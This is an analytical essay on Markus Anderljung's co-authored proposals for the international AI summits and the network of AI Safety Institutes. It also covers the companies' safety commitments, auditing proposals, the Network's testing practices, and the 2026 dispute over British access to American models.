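# Markus Anderljung on international AI governance and the network of AI Safety Institutes

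## Markus Anderljung and the institutions he writes about

Markus Anderljung is a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation with its main office in London. Most of his work concerns frontier AI (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time) and what governments should require of the companies that build it. Since late 2023 he has also put his name to several texts on how countries should jointly deal with such models.

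In broad terms, Anderljung favours a regular series of international summits that centres on frontier AI and includes both the United States and China. He wants the network of AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, to run joint tests and publish the results. He looks mostly to national and EU regulation for binding rules.

Anderljung may not want the summits confined to frontier AI. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (Dennis, Clifford et al., January 2025), a GovAI post he co-wrote, calls the trust and safety of advanced AI "a natural choice" of scope. But *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a memo that lists him among thirty names, adds a second track on the public benefits of AI, open to many more countries.

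The point about regulation is an inference from where he has put his effort. His GovAI biography page lists 35 publications, 15 of them under "AI Regulation". Only one, a report on whether EU rules would spread abroad (the "Brussels Effect"), has cross-border governance in its title. Neither of his two GovAI posts on the summits ranks national law above international agreement. The earlier post, *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, by Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues, proposed a working group to find out whether frontier AI needs any new international institutions, so he and his co-authors were treating that question as open in early 2024.

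### His posts

GovAI's *Team* page now lists Markus Anderljung as Principal Researcher and John Halstead as Director of Research, though many references still give Anderljung's old title, Director of Policy and Research. The change seems to have happened during 2026, since Halstead was still leading the threat-modelling team when GovAI wrote its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) at the start of the year.

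His one government post was a secondment to the UK Cabinet Office as a Senior AI Policy Specialist, where he advised on the British approach to regulating AI. He belongs to the Expert Group on AI Futures at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The *Markus Anderljung* page of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists him as an Adjunct Fellow in its Technology and National Security Program.

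Anderljung has come closest to writing rules himself through his work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most advanced models, which the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk". The code spells out how a company can meet these obligations. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names Anderljung as a vice-chair of Working Group 4. The code is voluntary but the obligations are law, as the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety and security chapter explain in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that doesn't follow the code must comply with the Act some other way.

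Anderljung and his employer, GovAI, have close ties to the institutions he writes about. GovAI and the UK institute together hosted a conference in November 2024 at which companies reported on their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which model capabilities would trigger which precautions. Jade Leung, who helped to found GovAI, is now the UK institute's chief technology officer and advises the Prime Minister on AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a recurring scientific review that the first summit commissioned, thanks Anderljung for comments on its November 2025 update. So when Dennis and colleagues credit the summits with "remarkable progress", they are judging work that GovAI and people close to it helped to produce. These ties give them unusually good knowledge of how the process runs, but are also a reason to check their verdict against the views of people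 with less at stake.

### What an AI Safety Institute is

An AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, lists three jobs for these institutes: technical research, testing models before their release, and guidance for companies and the public sector. One government office rarely does all three. The case for combining them is that the science of testing is young, so the people who write the guidance need to work closely with the people who run the tests. A government with such an office also has its own experts to consult and doesn't have to take a company's word for what a model can do.

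Most of these offices rely on developers' consent. Elizabeth Kelly, then the director of the US institute, told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests, but companies can withdraw such commitments. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, writes in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that the institutes "will only guide regulation, not make it". The exception is the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act and does the work of a safety institute on the side. The think tank doubts that the office can do both well, noting that more than 100 days after its launch it had neither a head of its safety unit nor a chief scientist.

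Britain and the United States were the first to announce institutes, around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The UK institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier models that the government had set up that spring. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* lists the two institutes among the summit's major tangible results. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in the first half of 2024. Japan created a new institute, while Singapore and the EU each gave an existing body extra duties.

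Their funding varied widely. The Centre for Future Generations put the UK institute's initial funding at £100 million and the US institute's at $10 million for 2024–25, with €46.5 million for the EU AI Office and 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for Canada. These figures can't be ranked directly because they cover different periods and the EU office has a much wider set of duties. Still, the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had given its institute comparatively little money, and Congress could change the amount every year.

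### The Network and the new names

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched an international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya took the last place, although Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement in Seoul and seemed likely to join. In its mission statement, the network described its members as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). It brings together people who build and run tests, and has no authority over its members or over companies.

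China, the second-largest AI power, is not in the Network. This matters for Anderljung's position because the summits and the Network do different jobs for different groups of countries. The US and China have both attended the summits since 2023, while the Network does technical work among a smaller group. Dennis and colleagues ask the Network to test and report more, but that would not by itself bring China in.

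Three bodies then dropped the word "safety" from their names in under ten months. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and directed it towards threats such as cyber-attacks, weapons and serious crime, and away from bias and free speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was to be the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing, and its new duties included guarding American companies against foreign rules that Washington thinks burdensome. After a meeting in San Diego, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December. The UK government's official notice, *Efforts to share best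 practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, also named Britain as coordinator.

The American body changed quite a lot besides its name, at least on paper. It began as a partner in common safety work and now has the task of resisting other countries' regulation. The British case is less clear. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, read the arrival of Adam Beaumont from GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, as a further step towards defence and away from safety. But Beaumont's appointment was interim. In August 2026 the post went to Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete also worked on the thirty-name memo on the summits, as one of its four primary authors. The Network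 has kept going. It met in Seoul in 2026 and published a document on good practice in testing, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presents as a continuation of earlier work.

The two GovAI posts and the memo all predate the renamings. In them, Anderljung and his co-authors use "AISIs" to mean bodies with the original mandates, at a time when the US government was still leading the effort.

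### The summits

The run of summits has had four instalments:

- November 2023, Bletchley Park, hosted by the United Kingdom: the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, which 28 countries, China among them, and the European Union signed.
- May 2024, Seoul, hosted by South Korea with the United Kingdom: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by 16 companies that include publishing a safety framework.
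- February 2025, Paris, hosted by France: a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.
- February 2026, New Delhi, hosted by India: a declaration on the impact of AI.

The summits' official titles changed from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets the French title as a deliberate move from managing risk to promoting the use of AI. The two GovAI posts date from before that shift was complete, one from between Bletchley and Seoul and the other from a few weeks before Paris.

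### Whose views are they?

Anderljung rarely writes alone, and the main texts on international questions are all joint work. GovAI says on both of its summit posts that they represent their authors' views and not the organisation's, so it would be wrong to attribute them to GovAI. It would not be quite right to attribute them to Anderljung either, since he is one of six authors on the first post and one of five on the second.

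Attributing the memo's views to Anderljung requires still more caution. The memo, by Velasco and colleagues, lists thirty authors in three tiers. Four primary authors did most to set its direction and content, five more are main co-authors, and Anderljung is among the remaining 21, who are listed as secondary co-authors. The memo also states that "authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation made in this paper."

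That matters for two texts Anderljung signed in January 2025, which differ on how often the summits should meet. Dennis and colleagues thought the existing gap of six to nine months "may make sense" given how fast AI was moving, though they admitted that heads of state would find the pace hard to keep up. Velasco and colleagues recommended one summit a year, with smaller meetings of ministers and technical staff in between. The two proposals are close enough that one person could accept both, but the texts don't show which one he prefers.

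Agreement between the texts is better evidence of Anderljung's own views. Under the proposals in both January 2025 texts, the summit series would centre on frontier AI and the Network would feed into it, so it is fairly safe to attribute those views to him. But Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's executive director, and Robert Trager, its lead on international governance, also signed both posts and the memo, and Trager was the memo's senior author. The consistent position on the summits may therefore be largely theirs.

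Anderljung's own views are clearest in interviews. Speaking to Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he went through the tools a regulator might use on frontier AI: legal liability, licensing, risk assessment, audits, and monitoring after release. The next best sources are essays with a single co-author, such as the one on frontier regulation that he and the economist Anton Korinek published in Lawfare in January 2024. When two people write a short piece, each can reasonably be assumed to agree with all of it. The interview and the essay both deal mainly with regulation, so they show what he thinks a government should ask of developers. His views on what governments should ask of one another are mostly mixed with other people's.

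## What he wanted from the AI summits after Bletchley

Anderljung and his co-authors wanted the summits to last, and much of what they proposed comes from a fear that the series would go stale. *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, by Garfinkel and colleagues, starts from that fear. The post is undated but most likely dates from early 2024, because they describe the December 2023 interim report by the UN's AI advisory body as recent and the May 2024 Seoul summit as still some way off.

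### The case for an ambitious second summit

The six authors argue that international forums often become less productive over time. Participants lose sight of a forum's purpose, or stop believing it can be achieved, and then attend only as a formality. Governments and companies also notice how much effort others are making and adjust their own to match. Before each summit, a government decides how senior a delegation to send, how much work to put into the negotiations beforehand and whether to sign anything bold. If others are doing little, it will tend to do little too. Ambition can spread in the same way. By this argument, an early summit matters more than a late one because it sets the level of effort that everyone then matches.

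This is plausible, but the authors give no example of a forum that decayed in this way, or of one that an early success rescued. They also leave out domestic politics. A government may cut its effort because a new party has taken office, whatever the other participants do, as roughly happened in the United States in January 2025.

Their goals for Seoul follow from the two causes of decay. They wanted the summit to remind participants of the purpose by building a shared view of the risks and of how unprepared the world was for them. Preliminary findings from the scientific report launched at Bletchley would cover the risks. To cover the lack of preparation, they suggested discussions or short papers on "preparedness gaps", such as weak methods for preventing misuse, immature auditing and missing safety standards. Their model was the UN's climate panel, which studies ways to limit and adapt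 to climate change as well as its likely effects.

To keep up participants' faith, the summit would show them progress. Research bodies such as the UK institute would present new findings. Governments would report on their work at home, the US on its executive order on AI and the EU on the AI Act. Seven companies would update the safety reports they had released for Bletchley, and the authors hoped more companies from outside the US and UK would write their own.

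The remaining goal was a roadmap, since the Bletchley Declaration had described the purpose of later summits only briefly. Garfinkel and colleagues wanted more specific aims, such as supporting international standards for developing and releasing frontier models. They also wanted "forward processes" that would run from one summit to the next. Companies might report on their safety practices every year, with independent experts commenting on the reports, and might promise to follow their own safety policies. Garfinkel and colleagues particularly liked policies with capability thresholds, which Anthropic and OpenAI already had. They also suggested a yearly update of the scientific report and a working group on new institutions.

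The Seoul summit achieved much of this. The interim scientific report came out in time, and 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* judged that the event kept up Bletchley's momentum. These results don't show that the post influenced the summit, since the British and Korean hosts may well have had the same ideas on their own.

### Three tests for Paris

A year later Anderljung signed a second post, this time on the Paris summit. Dennis and colleagues proposed to judge Paris by three results:

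- The series would have a secure future, with a clear scope, a regular schedule and an open way of choosing hosts.
- The US and China would both take part at a senior level.
- Governments and companies would show progress on what they had already promised.

The first test matters only if no other forum can do the same job, so the authors consider the alternatives. The G7 and the OECD occasionally invite China, but China doesn't accept these Western-led bodies as legitimate places to discuss global governance. The UN includes China, and they think it is good for dialogue and setting norms, but not for negotiating detailed technical agreements between major powers. The summits had involved both the US and China from the beginning, and had brought the heads of AI companies together with ministers.

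The US is needed because most of the leading AI companies are American, and a summit without it would have little influence over the people who build the models. The authors consider China necessary for any cooperation on risks that cross borders. People at GovAI had argued for including China before Bletchley. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim reported on an expert workshop where several participants thought the first summit might be the only chance to bring China in. The arguments were that China would more readily adopt rules it had helped write, and that its own AI policy might soon harden. One attendee disagreed because Chinese participation could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim added that other states might lose enthusiasm and that people would speak less freely on some subjects.

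Anderljung didn't write that earlier post, but the 2025 one uses similar reasoning. Dennis and colleagues point out that the summits are the only AI forum besides the UN where China sees itself as a founding member. The only drawback they mention is that balancing American and Chinese priorities may be the hardest diplomatic task of all.

Their own advice shows how hard it would be to keep both the Americans and the Chinese involved. For the Americans, they suggested putting security at the centre of the Paris summit's agenda, because the incoming Trump administration talked about AI in those terms. For the Chinese, they suggested finding areas of mutual concern, letting Chinese attendees help set the agenda, and encouraging Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. But a White House that treats AI as a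 matter of national security is likely to see China as its main rival.

The authors thought that locking in existing commitments might matter more than strengthening them, because demanding too much too quickly could drive participants away during the US presidential transition. They thought stronger commitments could wait until later summits.

This is quite a shift from early 2024. In the first post, ambition would keep participants committed, whereas in the second it might scare them off. Both views could be right at different times. Still, by the logic of the first post, caution is risky too, because a summit that only confirms old promises can easily become the formality that Garfinkel and colleagues had warned about.

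### A design for a permanent series

The thirty-name memo has the most detailed plan of the three texts. Velasco and colleagues published it on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. They were concerned that each host had improvised, choosing the guests and setting the agenda itself, and that nobody could be sure who would host the summit after next or what would happen to earlier promises.

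They proposed two tracks. Track 1 would be a core group that deals with the governance of advanced AI, perhaps with the leading companies as observers. To qualify, a country might need strong AI capabilities, jurisdiction over a leading developer, a concentration of experts or a developed regulatory framework. The memo's provisional list has 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

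A committee of Track 1 members would keep a multi-year roadmap and set the agenda for Track 1, while the host would set the agenda for Track 2. Hosting would rotate between regions. Track 1 countries within each region would bid to host, and the group would choose the winner two years in advance. The previous, current and next hosts would work together. Between the yearly summits, ministers and technical experts would meet to check progress on earlier promises.

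Velasco and colleagues wanted the secretariat to have a small core team that stays on from one summit to the next, alongside staff whom the host appoints. A fully independent office would give more continuity, but it would cost money, require long negotiations and have to be based somewhere. If it were based at the OECD, for example, China would be outside the organisation running it. Velasco and colleagues also worried about constraining the hosts. Britain and France had put a lot of political effort into their summits partly because they could shape them, and a rigid structure might remove that motive.

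### The United States and China in Paris and New Delhi

All three texts predate the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, so how Anderljung would mark the results is a guess.

The US sent its vice-president, J.D. Vance, to Paris but then refused to sign the final statement, as did the UK, which had started the series. China signed, which was a gain because it had stayed out of the Seoul Declaration. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatory countries on the day, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* later gave 61, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Dennis and colleagues got the senior American engagement they had asked for, but it brought no commitment. They had expected trouble over the US and China, but their post doesn't raise the possibility of a British refusal.

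Both powers endorsed the declaration in New Delhi a year later. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives the total as 88 countries and international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later figure of 91. Formally, New Delhi passes the second test better than Paris did.

The US and China both signed the declaration from the India AI Impact Summit, which was probably easy because it required so little of either. The declaration took much of its language from past UN resolutions and left out frontier AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports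 that the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, came to promote American AI products and that the US explicitly rejected global governance of AI. China sent a vice-minister with a smaller delegation than in Paris, perhaps because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday.

### What became of the companies' promises

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were much more demanding. As IAPS summarises them, a company had to assess risks throughout a model's life and say which level of risk would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The companies were to publish their frameworks in time for the Paris summit.

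A week after the summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had missed the deadline for at least part of the promise. Four more companies joined the original 16, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework, now including Meta and xAI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

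METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The Chinese result is particularly weak. The Chinese companies 01.AI and Minimax had joined Zhipu AI as signatories, but none of the three had published a framework, and Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance don't appear on the list.

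Some of the published frameworks also don't make the promise. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in only eight. Cohere's and Naver's frameworks had neither.

A critic can fairly say that voluntary promises bind nobody. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on earlier promises they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), the companies averaged just 17%.

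Dennis and colleagues had anticipated this problem, and argued that regular public scrutiny would hold companies to their word if they had to report to every summit. The idea was reasonable, but the counts cited here all come from non-profits and academics. At the next summit, in New Delhi, the companies instead promised to share anonymised insights on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, which IAPS describes as a retreat from Seoul.

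A better defence is that voluntary promises can be a step towards law. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report and is one of the memo's thirty authors, said at the time that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the Seoul commitments. That has partly happened. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the EU's code of practice, which Anderljung helped to draft, built on the summit commitments.

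The law seems to work better than the promise did. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The institute still thinks the frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

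Dennis and colleagues had also asked for progress on the International AI Safety Report and the Network under this test, and both did better. The report continued after the Paris summit, with updates still appearing in November 2025, and the Network kept meeting under its new name.

### The series survived, but its subject changed

The next summit is scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo (2026) reported from New Delhi that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Hosts are now known two summits ahead, as both the Paris post and the memo recommended, but the 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva is a longer gap than either recommended.

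The choice of hosts fits the plans only loosely. Switzerland couldn't bid under the memo's rules, because it isn't on the provisional Track 1 list. But the authors also wanted neutral venues, and Switzerland is an obvious one. Dennis and colleagues had suggested that a leading AI state and another country host each summit together. The Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), but neither country is a leading AI state in the way the US and China are.

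The plans for the summits' scope have failed so far. Anderljung's co-authored texts focus on frontier AI, which the New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention. The Geneva summit may come a little closer, since the Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and made safe use part of one of its two priorities, the other being prosperity.

Even Dennis and colleagues allowed that the broad Paris programme could bring in emerging AI powers such as India and make room for talks on sharing the benefits of AI. India then became the first country from the Global South to host a summit. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a set of essays from Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) consider what that precedent means for later international talks. A government with no frontier AI company of its own may well care more about access to the technology than about the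 thresholds in an American company's safety framework.

But a wide agenda doesn't guarantee that the public interest gets more attention. In New Delhi a lot of the attention went to money, and the Indian government announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) call for a more "people-centered" approach to AI, not a narrow safety summit. Yet they too describe the original vision as diluted, and each summit as a tussle between the host's ambitions and the AI industry.

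The harder objection is that a small group of countries would decide for the rest. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers don't control the governance of AI, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Velasco and colleagues reply that a small group reaches agreement more easily, that other countries already have the UN, and that Track 2 gives them a place at the summits. This only partly answers the objection, because Track 2 countries would have no vote on the next host and no say over the frontier AI agenda, though a dangerous model could harm their citizens as much as anyone's.

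The record of the summits also suggests that the core group needn't be so small. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed the declaration on frontier risks praised in all three texts. The signatories included Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, none of which is on the memo's list of 16. The difference between Bletchley and New Delhi probably had less to do with the number of countries than with the British host's choice of frontier AI as the subject.

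## What the AI Safety Institutes and their network are for

In the texts Anderljung co-wrote, an AI Safety Institute finds out what a model can do and tells the people who have power over its developer. Its main job is to test models before companies release them. Dennis and colleagues thought this especially important because governments were starting to see model safety as a matter of national security. Garfinkel and colleagues also wanted the British and American institutes to brief the Seoul summit on recent research, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. An institute also means that ministers don't have to rely on the companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy with recommendations, describes how the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, complained shortly before Bletchley that only the developers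 were testing frontier models, which he called "marking their own homework".

Dennis and colleagues hoped the Network's members would use the Paris summit to announce new joint research projects, plan their next meeting and commit to more regular public reporting. They also suggested that the institutes present their latest results there, including those from joint tests. These were modest requests that included no power to set binding rules, and a government could probably have agreed to all of them without changing a law.

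They seem to be wrong that companies agreed at Seoul to give access for testing before release. The agreement most likely dates from Bletchley, six months earlier. Ritchie and colleagues, including Anderljung, write that one result of Bletchley was a deal between governments and developers to test models together. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also places the agreement there. The Network's founding text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), refers to a statement on safety testing from the leaders' session at Bletchley. Companies may have repeated the promise at Seoul.

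### Keeping the British institute apart from a regulator

*From Turing to Tomorrow* is better evidence of Anderljung's own views than the summit posts, since it has only three authors and he shares first authorship with Oliver Ritchie. The paper recommends that Britain set up a regulator for frontier AI with enforcement powers. By law, companies would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft and give the regulator relevant information, among other duties.

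Ritchie and colleagues lean against making the institute the regulator, though they say only that the best option "might" include keeping the two apart. Their reason is that companies may cooperate less freely with a body that can punish them. They thought this argument would be stronger if the Trump administration treated foreign regulation of American models as overreach. The institute would inform the regulator's work with its expertise, much as the National Cyber Security Centre advises the British government on cyber-attacks.

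Their section on frontier regulation doesn't propose giving the institute a statute or a legal right to test models. Presumably the institute would still rely on companies' consent, and the regulator would step in if a company refused.

The authors think highly of the institute. They quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who was surprised to find a government body that moved as fast as a start-up and began large-scale tests as soon as it had access to a model. They also cite the institute's November 2024 conference with GovAI in California as a sign that Britain was still leading on safety under its new government. The conference was meant to speed up the design and use of safety frameworks.

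GovAI is the institute's partner, so it would have something to lose if companies began to avoid the institute. Its case for separation could still be right, and the Centre for Future Generations had similar doubts about combining the two jobs in the EU AI Office. But praise from a partner and from a company being tested isn't strong evidence that the institute is tough enough.

### Private auditors and public oversight

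In January 2026 Anderljung co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information verify companies' claims about safety and security. Private firms would do most of the checking under this plan. The paper is weaker evidence of Anderljung's views than the chapter is, because he is one of 48 authors and only the corresponding author, Miles Brundage, is taken to endorse every claim.

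The authors accept that government testing works, since the British and American institutes have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. But they doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough experts, or adapt quickly enough to new kinds of model. They also don't want any one institution to have too much power over AI oversight. They would therefore have private firms do the audits, while governments set minimum standards for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and penalise negligent or misleading audits. Company accounts are audited in roughly this way.

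An audit would also cover more than an institute's typical test. Most outside assessments examine a model at one moment, whereas auditors would examine the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the first, and they want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

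The obvious weakness of private auditing is that auditors depend on the companies they audit for income, and frontier AI has only a handful of potential clients. Brundage and colleagues point to the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, which showed what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and other ways of paying for audits. A publicly funded institute doesn't depend on the companies for its income, which seems a good reason to keep one even if private auditing grows.

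### What the Network produces

The Network began without a clear task. CSIS noted that the Seoul statement set no specific goals or mechanisms and only listed what cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research, sharing information and developing tests together. The Network has since narrowed its work to the science of testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

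AI Safety Institutes can't check or pool each other's results until they agree on details such as how many attempts a model gets at each task. Suppose the British and Japanese institutes give the same model the same hacking tasks, but the British institute allows ten attempts at each task and counts one success as a pass, while the Japanese institute allows only one attempt. The British institute will probably report that the model is more dangerous than the Japanese institute does.

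The Network's first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, addresses this problem. It was published in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. As the AI Security Institute summarises it, an evaluator first decides what the test should find out and chooses a suitable benchmark, or standard set of tasks. The evaluator then chooses the settings under which the model produces its answers and the rules for scoring them, both of which must be comparable across tests. The next step is repeated work on "capability elicitation", which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Without it, a dangerous model can look harmless because the tester used it badly. Good logs make it possible to trace faults afterwards.

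Members have also written separately on open questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they run their tests, but should withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get round a model's safeguards. The French institute advised evaluators who are short of time and staff to choose what to test first by starting from the decision the test is meant to inform. The Network plans to turn next to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

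The Network's record is mixed when measured against the Paris post. The Network has kept meeting, and it has published a list of agreed practices and a guide within six months. Both documents cover how to test, but Dennis and colleagues had also wanted the public to hear what the tests found.

### A coordinator, standards and China

Others wanted more structure. In *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*, Bello (2024) called on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for someone to coordinate the institutes' joint work. Britain took on that role in December 2025, and the UK government expects it to help shape how countries measure AI. Britain is a member with its own interests, so this is still some way from an independent secretariat. The secretariat in the thirty-name memo that Anderljung signed was for the summits. For the Network, Velasco and colleagues recommended only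 regular contact with the summit series, for example by sharing information and matching schedules.

A role in standards would be a bigger step for the institutes. Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, report on an expert workshop where participants thought the institutes could develop standards and coordinate outside testers, as well as do testing themselves. The Network may be moving into this role informally. The American institute was housed at NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the February list of agreed practices reflects much of that institute's work, including a draft guide to benchmark testing. If companies and auditors adopt the Network's methods, it will have set a standard without formal authority,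 and the country that writes the first draft will have a lot of influence over the result.

China is the hardest case. Velasco and colleagues warned that it might feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on a network it doesn't belong to, and suggested finding ways for the Network to work with non-members. China has a possible counterpart, which Ziosi and colleagues call the Chinese AI Safety Network. The memo's two tiers of participation were meant for the summits, but they could also work for the Network. China could then compare testing methods with the members without seeing confidential results on American models.

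There is a decent technical case for including China in the Network, since a common way of measuring dangerous capabilities is useful even between rivals, but the politics are much less favorable. NIST said American participation was partly meant to "counter authoritarian influence", which makes even a lower tier for China look unlikely for now.

### Losing access to American models

The British institute's reliance on consent became a practical problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release. American officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a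 blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Ross Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The administration reversed its position within about two weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again give the institute early access.

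In this case, the pressure on voluntary testing came from the companies' own government, although critics usually worry that companies will stop cooperating. The companies have reasons to want testing, and Ritchie and colleagues note that dozens of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, once urged Congress to keep the American institute.

A British law could require a company to hand over a model before selling it in Britain. But Ritchie and colleagues concede that companies might leave the relatively small British market if Britain imposed demands they didn't already meet. A company caught between British law and the White House would probably side with the White House. The episode also weakens one of their arguments for separating the institute from a regulator. They feared that Washington would resent foreign regulation, yet it objected to voluntary tests by a body that regulates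 nobody. Perhaps Washington would have taken longer to give way to a regulator, but that is a guess.

An institute that lost early access could still test models after their public release, and it could test open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without asking the developer. But it would lose the chance to find faults before release. It would also lose the deeper access that Brundage and colleagues say a few government institutes have had, for instance to a model's written reasoning and to companies' internal documents.

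Even with full access, an institute can't make a company fix the problems it finds. Developers have made real fixes so far, but these don't show what a company would do if a fix meant delaying an important release. A regulator would matter most in that situation, and the chapter's proposal at least includes one.

### The American and British bodies in late 2026

The American body, which first convened the Network, has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials have recently been reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Dennis and colleagues had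 instead asked the Network for more regular public reporting.

American testing policy is also hard for outsiders to examine. In August the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing how well advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the government hadn't published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the administration had withheld key documents from a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement with it in September. There may be good security reasons to keep some details of hacking tests secret, but it is harder to see why the whole framework should be.

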